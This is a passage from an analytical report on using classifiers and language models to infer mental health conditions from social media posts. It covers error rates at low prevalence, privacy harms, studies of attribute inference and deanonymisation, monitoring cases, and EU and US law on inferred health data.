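| 50% | 5,000 | 4,150 | 566 | 88% |
| 8.1% | 810 | 672 | 1,040 | 39% |
| 5% | 500 | 415 | 1,075 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 83 | 1,120 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 1,131 | 0.7% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Precision falls because, when a condition is rarer, fewer people have it and more people can be flagged by mistake. To reach 88% precision at a prevalence of 5% with the same recall, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.4%.

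A positive label still multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by $s/f$, or about 7.3, whatever the prevalence. At 5% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 19 without the label to 7.3 to 19 with it. Someone who doesn't get the label has about a 1% chance of having the condition. The label could be useful for deciding whom to offer a questionnaire, but it would be a mistake to tell a person who gets it that they are probably depressed.

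Ernala and colleagues' classifier trained on clinical diagnoses flagged 14 of 20 patients and one of nine healthy people, a precision of 93%. If 1% of a population had schizophrenia and these error rates held, its precision would be about 6%. Nine healthy people are far too few to estimate the false-positive rate well, so the true precision in that population could be much higher or lower.

The 28% for depression is probably optimistic for an ordinary population. Mankarious and colleagues excluded from the comparison group everyone who had posted anything related to mental health. This reduced the risk of including people with a diagnosis, but it also removed many people without depression who are hard to classify correctly, such as those who had written about a brother's depression or their own recovery. An ordinary population would include these people, and the classifier would probably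 flag them more often than it flagged the comparison group.

The figures also measure agreement with stated diagnoses, and Shani and Stade cite evidence that a self-reported history of depression agrees only modestly with diagnostic interviews. A positive label for someone who had depression in 2019 and has been well since would count as correct. Conversely, some of the 1,075 people counted as false alarms could have undiagnosed depression.

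### Correcting a population estimate

Researchers who want only the share of people with a condition don't need to know which labels are wrong. If they know the error rates, they can subtract the expected false alarms. The share of people labelled, $q$, is $s\pi + f(1-\pi)$, as in the earlier discussion of trends. Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the 5% example, the classifier labels 14.9% of people positive, nearly three times the true share. The correction gives (0.149 − 0.113) / (0.83 − 0.113) ≈ 0.05, which is the true share.

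This works only if $s$ and $f$ are right for the new population. In the next table, the true prevalence is always 5%, and the researcher always uses the old values, $s$ = 83% and $f$ = 11.3%.

| Actual error rates in the new population | Share labelled | "Corrected" estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Recall falls to 60% | 13.8% | 3.4% |
| False-positive rate rises to 15% | 18.4% | 9.9% |
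| False-positive rate falls to 7% | 10.8% | −0.7% |

The researcher would notice the error in the last row, because prevalence can't be negative. But an estimate of 9.9% looks plausible, although it is twice the true figure, and the MindSET classifier could easily produce it. Suppose the kind of people whom the team removed from the comparison group make up a fifth of everyone without depression, and the classifier flags 30% of these people. The overall false-positive rate is then about 15%.

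False positives affect the prevalence estimate more than recall does because 95% of the population doesn't have the condition and could be wrongly labeled positive. If the actual false-positive rate is one percentage point higher than the researcher thinks, the estimate is about 1.3 points too high. A one-point error in recall changes the estimate by only 0.07 points.

A classifier's error rates often change a great deal on new text. Rizwan and colleagues found that their symptom classifier did poorly on ordinary tweets, and they conclude that researchers should check a classifier on the text they want to study before drawing conclusions about a population. Human readers' judgements are enough to estimate how many tweets express a symptom, but estimating how many people are depressed would require clinical assessments of those people.

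With such assessments, researchers may have little need for the classifier. Suppose clinicians interview a random sample of 500 users and find that 25 have depression. This gives a direct estimate of 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the researchers instead use the 500 interviews to measure the classifier's error rates, then use those rates to correct its estimate for millions of users, the margin is about 4 points. Labelling millions of people doesn't help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which they measured on only the 475 people without depression. The classifier would save work if they could reuse the error rates next year or in another country, but they would need new interviews to know whether the rates still held.

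## What can happen to people whose posts are labelled?

Researchers can sometimes correct a population estimate for wrong labels, but this doesn't help a person who was labelled wrongly. A condition label stored beside a username is inferred health data, which means information about a person's health that was derived from other data rather than supplied by the person as health information. The person may never learn that the label exists.

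### From a post to a health record

A company can copy a support forum post such as "Awake at 4 again" and record "depression" beside the username. The company then holds a claim about the writer's health that the writer never made, and deleting the post doesn't delete the record.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory called contextual integrity, which helps explain why "the writer chose to publish" is a common but incomplete defence of labelling posts. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the kind of information, the setting, who receives it and on what terms. People who read a support forum often have similar troubles, and the writer hopes for sympathy or advice from them. A firm that screens tenants can see the same post, but reads it to judge the writer, who was addressing only the forum.

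The reply is stronger when there is only one reader. A neighbour could always find a post and draw conclusions from it, but reading years of posts by thousands of people used to take more work than almost anyone would pay for, which gave ordinary users a good deal of protection. Automated labelling removes most of that work.

Much of what people post about their feelings isn't public. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 social media users in the UK. About 75% said they shared Facebook posts about their state of mind with friends only, and 11.5% said they posted them publicly. Outsiders can't easily collect friends-only posts, but the platform can label them.

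### Why a wrong label is hard to contest

A correct label can harm people by revealing a condition they had kept private. A manager who learns that an employee has bipolar disorder may quietly pass them over for promotion. Ford and colleagues note that some patients hide depressive symptoms even from their doctors, partly because they worry about employers seeing their medical records. If a program infers the condition from their posts, they lose the choice to keep it private.

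People wrongly labelled as having a condition can face the same stigma. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* describes a focus group of 26 Twitter users who broadly supported using public posts to monitor the population's health, as long as the users stayed anonymous. They thought wrongly labelling an identifiable person as depressed would be stigmatising.

The label is difficult to contest, even for someone who finds out about it. A patient who disputes a diagnosis can ask the clinician for the reasons and point to a symptom the clinician misunderstood, but a classifier's output comes with a number and usually no reasons. To show that the label is wrong, the person may have to disclose their medical history, which is more private than the posts. If the classifier has no category for people without a condition, ruling out "depression" only causes the person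 to be labelled with another condition.

The label can also expose someone other than the person who posted. If a father asks a forum about his daughter's lithium, a classifier may wrongly label him "bipolar" when it is his daughter who may have the condition. He can delete the post, but she may not know he wrote it.

### What models can infer about a writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that language models can infer personal details from ordinary comments. The researchers collected comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. Accuracy reached about 85% when a model had one guess and 95% when it had three. One person had complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed them in Melbourne, where drivers use that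 manoeuvre. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

None of the eight attributes was a health condition. Members of the research team decided the correct answers by reading the same users' comments, which came from forums chosen because people were likely to mention personal details there. The experiment therefore shows that models can match careful readers at picking up clues, but it didn't test whether they can detect an illness that a careful reader would miss. Staab and colleagues also warn that someone could use the inferred location, age and sex to identify a writer, then attach what the posts suggest about their mental health to a real name.

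Later work inferred more attributes and automated more of the process. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports an average of 86 inferred attributes per Reddit user. Large models aren't always necessary. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple classifiers often predicted a commenter's gender, country or personality type better than a naive guess, though results varied by subreddit.

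*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) focuses on weak clues that build up across a user's posts. A post about skipping lunch or leaving a football team means little on its own, but a reader who sees both alongside twenty posts written at 4 a.m. may start to suspect depression. A user who thinks about each post separately won't easily notice what the posts reveal together.

A few posts may still carry much of the information. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler that traces each guess about age, income or occupation back to particular posts. Removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. Someone with such a tool could edit a few posts instead of deleting their account. Editing a few posts would probably help less with a depression classifier that relies on how often someone writes "I", because people use the word throughout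 their posts.

### Health inferences from phones and chats

Two studies from autumn 2026 did look at health, but neither used social media posts. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 people to install an app that read their calendar, contacts, current location and ten of their photos. Language models then produced five inferences about each person. About 8.5% of the inferences (roughly 200) concerned medical conditions and 2.6% (roughly 60) concerned mental health. The app inferred that one participant had ADHD and took Concerta, a drug for it, and the participant confirmed both.

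Participants rated 49% of all inferences as accurate, 17% as somewhat accurate and 31% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. These figures are a poor measure of accuracy on health in particular, since 42% of the inferences were about location or money. About 24% of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", which made them more likely to be right. For example, the statement that you or someone close to you has experienced trauma would be true of many people.

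The phone data often contained the answer almost outright. For example, one inference about pregnancy came from a calendar entry for an ultrasound. A classifier that infers depression from the tone of someone's tweets has a much harder task, so the phone app's accuracy doesn't show that the classifier would be accurate too.

Of the inaccuracies that participants explained, 19% involved the wrong time and 12% the wrong person. One participant wrote that they had been involved in something "but no longer am". A condition label based on an old post is wrong in the same way if the writer has since recovered.

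In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated chatbot conversations using 240 profiles from an American health survey. One model played each person and another played a supportive chatbot. A model that hadn't seen the profile then tried to reconstruct it from the conversation. It guessed current or past mental health conditions in 234 conversations and was right in 95% of those.

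That figure is too high to expect from real conversations. The simulated users knew their own profiles and were told to talk about a difficult period. When Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on transcripts of real counselling, the model found evidence about mental health conditions in 57.5% of sessions, compared with 97.5% of the simulated conversations. They conclude that their method probably overestimates the exposure of mental health information. The lower figure still comes from people talking to a counsellor, so it can't be applied to people posting about everyday topics such as football.

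### Putting a name to a username

Many people write about their mental health under a pseudonym, which protects them only while nobody can connect it to their name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can make that connection. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

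Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, the model identified 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right. Matching two halves of the same person's activity across film forums on Reddit was much harder. When the team required 99% of the proposed matches to be correct, their method found only 2.8% of the true matches.

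Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms no longer offer the practical protection they once did. This seems right for someone who has spent ten years mentioning their job, town and hobbies under one username, but is less clear for someone who opens a new account to write three posts about panic attacks, because those posts give little information to match.

Errors in naming add to errors in labelling. Suppose a company runs the MindSET depression classifier on a population where 5% of people are depressed, so that 28% of its positive labels are right. The company then names the people it has labelled, and 90% of the names are right. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 26% of its named records would be correct:

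$$0.9 \times 0.28 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 0.26$$

The second term covers people the company named by mistake but who happen to be depressed. The other 74% of the records would link a real person's name to a condition they don't have.

### What users accept

People's views depend on whose posts the software analyses and whether those users have agreed. Ford and colleagues asked people about analysing Facebook posts so that charities could advertise mental health services to users who might be depressed.

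| Question | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| Do you support this use of the software? | 60% |
| Would you consent to the analysis of your own posts? | 44% |
| Would you be comfortable if it happened without your explicit consent? | 15% |

The team recruited partly through mental health charities, and 62% of the respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them consider seeking help. The sample doesn't represent the British public, but it includes many of the people such a service would be meant to reach.

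Respondents were only a little more comfortable with targeting by mental health charities than by brands and businesses. Average comfort was 2.79 for charities and 2.44 for businesses, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. Respondents were also less comfortable with a human analysing their posts (2.25) than with an algorithm doing so (2.68). This is a problem for any service that wants to check its labels, because the obvious safeguard is to have a person read the posts.

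Americans may have become more accepting of mental health monitoring on social media during the pandemic. *Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2021) compared surveys from 2019, 2020 and 2021 that asked whether it was acceptable for a social media company to monitor posts for signs of depression in order to connect people at risk of self-harm with counselling. The odds of answering "acceptable" were 2.2 times as high in 2020 as in 2019 and stayed at about that level in 2021. For example, if 30% had found it acceptable in 2019, about 48% would have in 2020.

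However, the 2019 respondents came from one survey company's panel and the later ones from another's. Goetzen and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but the panels may still differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The question also described the most sympathetic use of the technology, so the answers don't show that people would accept the same monitoring by an advertiser.

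Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats and asked how comfortable they were with different recipients using them. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 if the chatbot's provider used an inference to improve its answers, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants had chosen to deal with the provider and felt they got something in return. Most were comfortable with most inferences, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman was taken aback when the system inferred that she might be socially isolated, because she hadn't expected her earlier chats to reveal it.

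Radway and colleagues found that participants were comfortable with 66% of accurate inferences about them but only 27% of extremely inaccurate ones. When participants explained why an accurate inference made them uncomfortable, 65% of the time they said the information was private. The study may have missed people with stronger objections, because participants had agreed to let a research app read their phones and about half of those eligible had declined or never accepted the invitation.

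In a YouGov (2025) poll, 21% of Americans said it was always acceptable for the US government to monitor a person's public social media posts, and 35% thought it was already monitoring theirs. The poll had no questions about health.

Patients may also accept some monitoring by the people who treat them. In *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, a UK survey of people with psychosis, about 60% found smartphone apps acceptable for this purpose, and most wanted them combined with in-person support. Such monitoring is very different from having a stranger label their tweets.

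### The case for inference

The people who build these systems point out how many people get no help. Ford and colleagues cite figures showing that only 37% of adults in England with depression receive treatment and that family doctors record fewer than half of likely cases. De Choudhury notes that Black and Hispanic Americans are significantly less likely than other groups to receive therapy. Someone who never visits a doctor may still write online every day. A program that detected a change in their posts could suggest a service months before they would have asked for one.

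Posts also have an advantage over questionnaires because people write them in daily life, rather than trying to recall in a clinic how they felt three weeks ago. They are also cheap to collect. Official US suicide figures arrive one to two years late, according to De Choudhury, so health agencies have to decide where to spend money without current figures.

*Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* (Prothro, 2025) discusses Molly Russell, a British girl who died after seeing a great deal of harmful content online. Her Twitter account contained signs that her mental health was getting worse, and Prothro argues that software could have detected them and alerted people she trusted. Not looking respected her privacy but missed a possible chance to help her, and anyone who opposes all such monitoring has to accept missing such chances. But signs that are clear after a death may be common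 among thousands of teenagers who are in no danger, so one case can't show how often an alert would be right.

De Choudhury describes two projects with promising results. In the first, computer scientists worked with clinicians at Northwell Health, an American health system, to recruit more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders who agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. The team trained a model on periods when patients were relatively well, so that it could flag periods that looked different. It detected 79% of relapses 30 days in advance, with a specificity of 71% and a precision of 66%.

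Those three numbers imply that about 42% of the test periods came before a relapse. If the share were 5% in routine care, about one alert in eight would be right. That might still help a clinician who knows the patient and can ring to check in.

In the other project, De Choudhury and colleagues worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, to estimate the number of suicides each week. They combined social media and search data with health service, economic and weather data. Their estimates had about half the weekly error of a model that used only past suicide figures, and less than a tenth of the annual error. This improvement helps with planning and doesn't require labelling individuals. The best estimates used all the sources together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from social media.

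Both projects measured how well a model predicts, but there is little evidence on whether anyone gets better as a result. *Testing a Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity*, the plan for a trial in which therapists would see summaries of their patients' online activity, states that nobody has shown that such monitoring improves patients' outcomes. It also cites a study of adolescents at risk of suicide whose therapists monitored their social media. Some of the adolescents said they might be less likely to look for support from peers online. They would then lose a source of help, and their therapists would have less data.

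Another objection to outreach is that services may lack the capacity to treat the people it finds. Ford and colleagues report that more than half of British patients wait over three months to start treatment other than medication, and 12% wait over a year. Finding more people would lengthen these waits. The researchers respond that charities also offer services, and that many people who could use them don't know they exist. The case for outreach is much stronger where a label leads to a service with places available.

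It also has to reach the right people. Of the 44 respondents who told Ford and colleagues how low mood affected their posting, 33 said they posted less. A classifier that needs text will have less of it from these people when their mood is low.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched Radar, an app that scanned tweets for phrases that might indicate suicidal thoughts. It alerted its users to such tweets from accounts they followed. The people who wrote the tweets hadn't signed up, and the app didn't tell them when it sent someone an alert about them.

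Prothro describes an immediate backlash over privacy and over the risk that stalkers and bullies would use the alerts to find people at their most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days. A critic quoted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected that such programmes "comfort onlookers who are worried about someone" without helping the person in trouble. The scanning and the backlash are well documented. The fear about bullies was reasonable, since anyone could follow a public account, but it concerned possible misuse, not reported attacks.

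Facebook decided itself when to intervene. Goetzen and colleagues write that it uses software and human reviewers to look for users in crisis, so that it can offer them resources or send first responders. Facebook said in 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

That number doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, how many would have found help anyway, or how many were frightened by an unexpected visit from the police. Measuring the benefit would require a comparison with similar people who received no visit. The harm from a mistake also depends heavily on the response. A platform can reasonably show a helpline number on weak evidence, because someone who doesn't need it can scroll past, but sending police to a home on the same evidence is much harder to defend.

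### Advertisers, schools and insurers

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported that a leaked Facebook document prepared for advertisers described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. The document is evidence that employees saw commercial value in such inferences, but not that an advertiser used them to reach a particular unhappy teenager.

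Some of the clearest records of false alarms come from schools. Many American districts pay companies to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. The district in Lawrence, Kansas, used a system called Gaggle. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that school officials there had judged nearly two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts over ten months to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The officials also said the system had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

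Both claims can be true. The alerts covered more than mental health, so the two-thirds isn't an error rate for detecting suicidal thoughts. But it does show what happens when software reads text by people who had no reason to write carefully. Even a tiny error rate adds up. Suppose a system wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless documents and each pupil writes 500 a year. If the errors are independent, about 39% of pupils would cause at least one false alarm a year:

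$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

A pupil who has to explain a short story to a counsellor may stop writing honestly on school computers. Pupils usually can't refuse the monitoring, because they need a school account to do their schoolwork.

Chatbot companies have begun to make similar inferences from private conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The company also introduced alerts for parents who had linked their account to a teenager's, which it would send if its systems and reviewers found signs of acute distress. An alert could lead a parent to save a teenager's life, but it might endanger a teenager whose distress is about the parent.

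Users also fear that mental health assessments based on public posts could affect credit card applications, insurance or careers, *Social Behavior and Mental Health* (2021) reports. A case that CBC News reported in 2009 shows how this might happen. Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian on sick leave for depression, lost her benefits and said that her insurer had cited Facebook photos of her enjoying herself at a party and on holiday. The insurer said it would not end a valid claim solely because of what someone had posted online.

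No classifier was involved, and the alleged mistake was the opposite one, treating a cheerful picture as evidence that someone was well. An insurer could make the same mistake with a no-condition label.

Health data is bought and sold without the consent of the people it describes, and a company can lose control of the data it has collected. Radway and colleagues cite a data broker's unauthorised collection of names, addresses and contact details for millions of people with particular medical conditions. They also describe the 2025 breach of Gravy Analytics, which had sold location data that included visits to medical offices. Neither case involved labels from posts.

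### How researchers treat the people they study

Researchers differ in whether they ask people before using their posts. Eichstaedt et al. and Ernala et al. asked patients for permission. Kim et al. used public forums with so many writers that asking each one would have been impractical. Researchers usually defend using posts without permission by saying that the posts were public and the published results are totals. De Choudhury argues that public access is not enough and that researchers should also consider what users expect others to infer from their posts.

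Ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and they often review research on public posts only lightly because the researchers never contact anyone. De Choudhury and colleagues identified a gap between ethics committees and the people whose data such studies use. In their review of the field, they also found that computational papers tend to treat people as data points. They recommend involving clinicians and affected people in designing the algorithms, and considering consequences that a board wouldn't normally review.

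A review board may ask whether a study could hurt the people in its dataset, but releasing the trained model can also hurt someone who joins the forum five years later. Anyone can run the public seven-label model on a colleague's comments. Requiring a login, as MentalBERT does, slows people down a little but involves no check on what they intend to do.

Quoting a post creates a more immediate risk. A reader can paste the quote into a search engine and may find the writer's account and everything else they have posted. Paraphrasing, as Rizwan and colleagues did, may not be enough if the paper also mentions that the writer is a nurse with twins in a small town, because models like those Lermen and colleagues tested can search for those facts without the exact words.

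If someone deletes a post about self-harm, copies that a researcher has already shared with other teams will stay in use unless each team checks for deletions. Researchers also don't always follow good practice on protecting identities, even when the data are very sensitive. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, a review of studies that used phones and wearable devices, found that only 6 of 42 studies explicitly mentioned anonymisation.

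Some of the privacy researchers took further steps to protect people. Staab and colleagues did all the labelling themselves instead of sending the profiles to outside workers. They kept the Reddit dataset private and released 525 synthetic examples in its place. Radway and colleagues deleted participants' raw data and did not publish their prompts. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent and avoided testing it on Hacker News or Reddit users who were really trying to stay anonymous.

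Those precautions make it hard for other teams to check results, because the data and prompts are private. A reasonable compromise is to let outside researchers test a model on a secure computer without being able to copy the posts from it. They could then discover, for example, that a classifier mistakes grief for depression, without receiving a list of bereaved people.

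## What do the law and platform rules allow?

In the European Union, a company that stores "depression" beside a user's name is processing health data. It needs a specific legal exception, even if the post was public and the label is wrong. US law depends much more on who makes the label and where the user lives, and it leaves large gaps. The platforms' own terms fill some of these gaps, but they bind outside developers more than the platforms.

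### When a deduction counts as health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about any identifiable person. It usually covers posts written under a pseudonym, because somebody can often connect the pseudonym to a name. Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive kinds of data, including data concerning health, unless a listed exception applies. "Processing" means almost anything a company can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it.

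A post about sleeping badly doesn't mention an illness, so it matters whether Article 9 covers deductions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has addressed this in several cases. *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an official website published the private interests of people who ran publicly funded bodies, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that Article 9 applied even though a name isn't sensitive in itself, because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

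The court declined to treat health differently, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data covers data that "reveal" a person's health status. There was a respectable argument for a distinction, since Article 9 refers to data "revealing" religion or political opinions but to data "concerning" health, which suggests a more direct link. The case was about sexual orientation, however, so the court's remarks on health were only part of its reasoning.

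In a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon (C-21/23), the CJEU ruled that a customer's order for a non-prescription medicine is health data because it links a person to the medicine and its uses (*Press Release No 159/24*, 2024). The court required only a certain degree of probability, not certainty, that the customer was buying the medicine for themselves.

The court has not ruled on a text classifier. But a classifier's condition label is a probabilistic inference, as is a conclusion about someone's health drawn from an order for tablets. The label also names the condition, which the order only suggests, so a court that protects the order would probably protect the label too.

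After the Lithuanian case, lawyers worried that hardly any text would fall outside Article 9 if health data included every text from which someone could deduce an illness (see, for example, JD Supra's *Is everything sensitive data?*). A July 2026 ruling sets some limit. It concerned an Austrian anti-doping agency that publishes the names of banned athletes, and the court did not treat doping data as health data in every case, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that context matters because naming a particular substance may reveal an athlete's medical condition. It adds that health data include information about past and future health.

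By the same reasoning, a comment about football isn't health data just because someone could run a classifier on it, but if a company runs the classifier and records "depression" beside the writer's name, that record is health data.

### Does posting in public waive the protection?

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which is the obvious defence for anyone who labels public posts. The CJEU read it narrowly in case C-252/21 (2023), which concerned Facebook's practice of linking users' accounts to their visits to other websites. It held that the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. Where a site offers privacy settings, the person must have knowingly chosen an unlimited audience. The exception covers only data that people publish about themselves.

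The table applies these tests to some invented posts.

| Post | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| "I was diagnosed with bipolar disorder last year", posted to everyone | Probably, for the stated diagnosis |
| The same words, posted to friends only | No |
| A father's public question about his daughter's lithium | No, for the daughter's health |
| Public posts about sleepless nights, from which a classifier infers depression | Probably not, for the inferred depression |

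A company could dispute the last answer by arguing that it used only public text and that any reader might have reached the same conclusion. That argument looks weak, because the writer published only the complaint about sleep, not the inferred depression, and the court interprets the exception strictly.

A later ruling supports this reading. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that this did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation to show him personalised advertising. By the same reasoning, tweeting about a past depression does not authorise a platform to search the rest of a person's activity for signs of a relapse.

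Even when the exception applies, it lifts only the ban in Article 9, and the company still needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's rights. In the Facebook case, the court found that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

Under the same ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the Article 9 ban applies to the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. This is a problem for anyone who downloads a whole forum, because any large collection from r/depression will contain many such items, including posts about relatives.

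The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's "vital interests", which could matter for suicide prevention, applies to health data only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The EU's Court of Justice also rejected this ground, in principle, for a social network's general collection of data (FRA, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023). When Facebook extended its suicide-risk software to other countries in 2017, it left out the EU.

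### Why a poor classifier is no defence

The CJEU ruled in the Facebook case that the Article 9 ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by arguing that a wrong label reveals nothing about anyone's health.

In 2025, the court applied the same principle to an advertisement on an online marketplace that suggested a woman offered sexual services. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) explains that the data were sensitive even though the claim was false. In the earlier example, where a depression classifier is right about only 28 of every 100 people it labels, the law would therefore protect the other 72 as well.

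Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. A label based on a diagnosis from 2014 may fail the accuracy requirement in 2026 even if it was once true.

How the accuracy rule applies to a prediction is less clear. The best answer is that accuracy depends on what the data are used for. A company could defend a record of "depression, 57%" as an accurate log of the classifier's output, but the record is inaccurate if the company uses it to decide how to treat someone who isn't depressed.

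A person can exercise these rights only if they know the label exists. Article 14 generally requires a company that didn't get the data from the people concerned to inform them within a month, but there are exemptions, notably for research where contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The court in the pharmacy case also allowed national laws that let competitors sue over a breach, so enforcement doesn't always depend on the person finding out.

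The United Kingdom kept Article 9 when it left the EU. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, whether Article 9 covers an inference depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation meant to draw it. An organisation that uses a classifier built to detect depression means to draw that inference, so in the UK, too, a low confidence score would be a weak argument that Article 9 doesn't apply.

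### What the EU may change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier draft would have limited Article 9's special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which could have excluded many inferred mental health labels. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal, to the relief of the chair of the EU's data protection board.

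The proposal contains a new exception for artificial intelligence. According to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, it would apply only where a developer does not aim to process sensitive data but some remain in the material anyway. This might help a company that unintentionally includes posts from r/depression when training a general language model on web pages, but it would not help someone who trains a depression classifier, because that person intends to process health data.

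Another clause concerns the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. noyb's *AI* (2026), published by the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues that the member states' version would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" by presuming that they have a legitimate interest. That would be a large change for ordinary posts, but the clause wouldn't by itself permit companies to label people with conditions, because a legitimate interest has never been an exception to Article 9. The bigger risk is that companies would find it easier to collect and keep posts from which they could later infer a condition.

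None of this is law yet, and the existing GDPR applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a text. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

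### Emotion recognition and advertising

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from what someone has written. An employer who uses AI to detect sadness in the text of an employee's messages therefore does not break the ban, although the GDPR may still apply.

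Other parts of the Act apply whether or not a system uses biometric data. The Act classifies software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, in an amending law that came up for adoption in June 2026. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring, in which rating people by their behaviour or inferred characteristics leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. The ban might cover a landlord's "stability score" based on years of forum posts, depending on how a court interpreted the law.

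Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. The ban applies regardless of the user's consent or the advertiser's motive, so a platform can't use an inferred depression label to target an advertisement for a counselling charity. The charity can still advertise on a page about depression, because that placement is based on the page's topic rather than a profile of the reader. Platforms run by small companies are exempt.

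### Why HIPAA rarely applies

The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data for them. It doesn't protect all information about people's health, though many Americans assume it does. HIPAA applies when a hospital adds "depression" to a patient's record, but not when a social network or data broker, acting on its own behalf, derives the same label from that person's posts. It also doesn't usually apply to university researchers who download public posts.

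Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers companies outside HIPAA. Its definition of consumer health data expressly includes health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond providing a service the person requested. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell them. Both individuals and the attorney general can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

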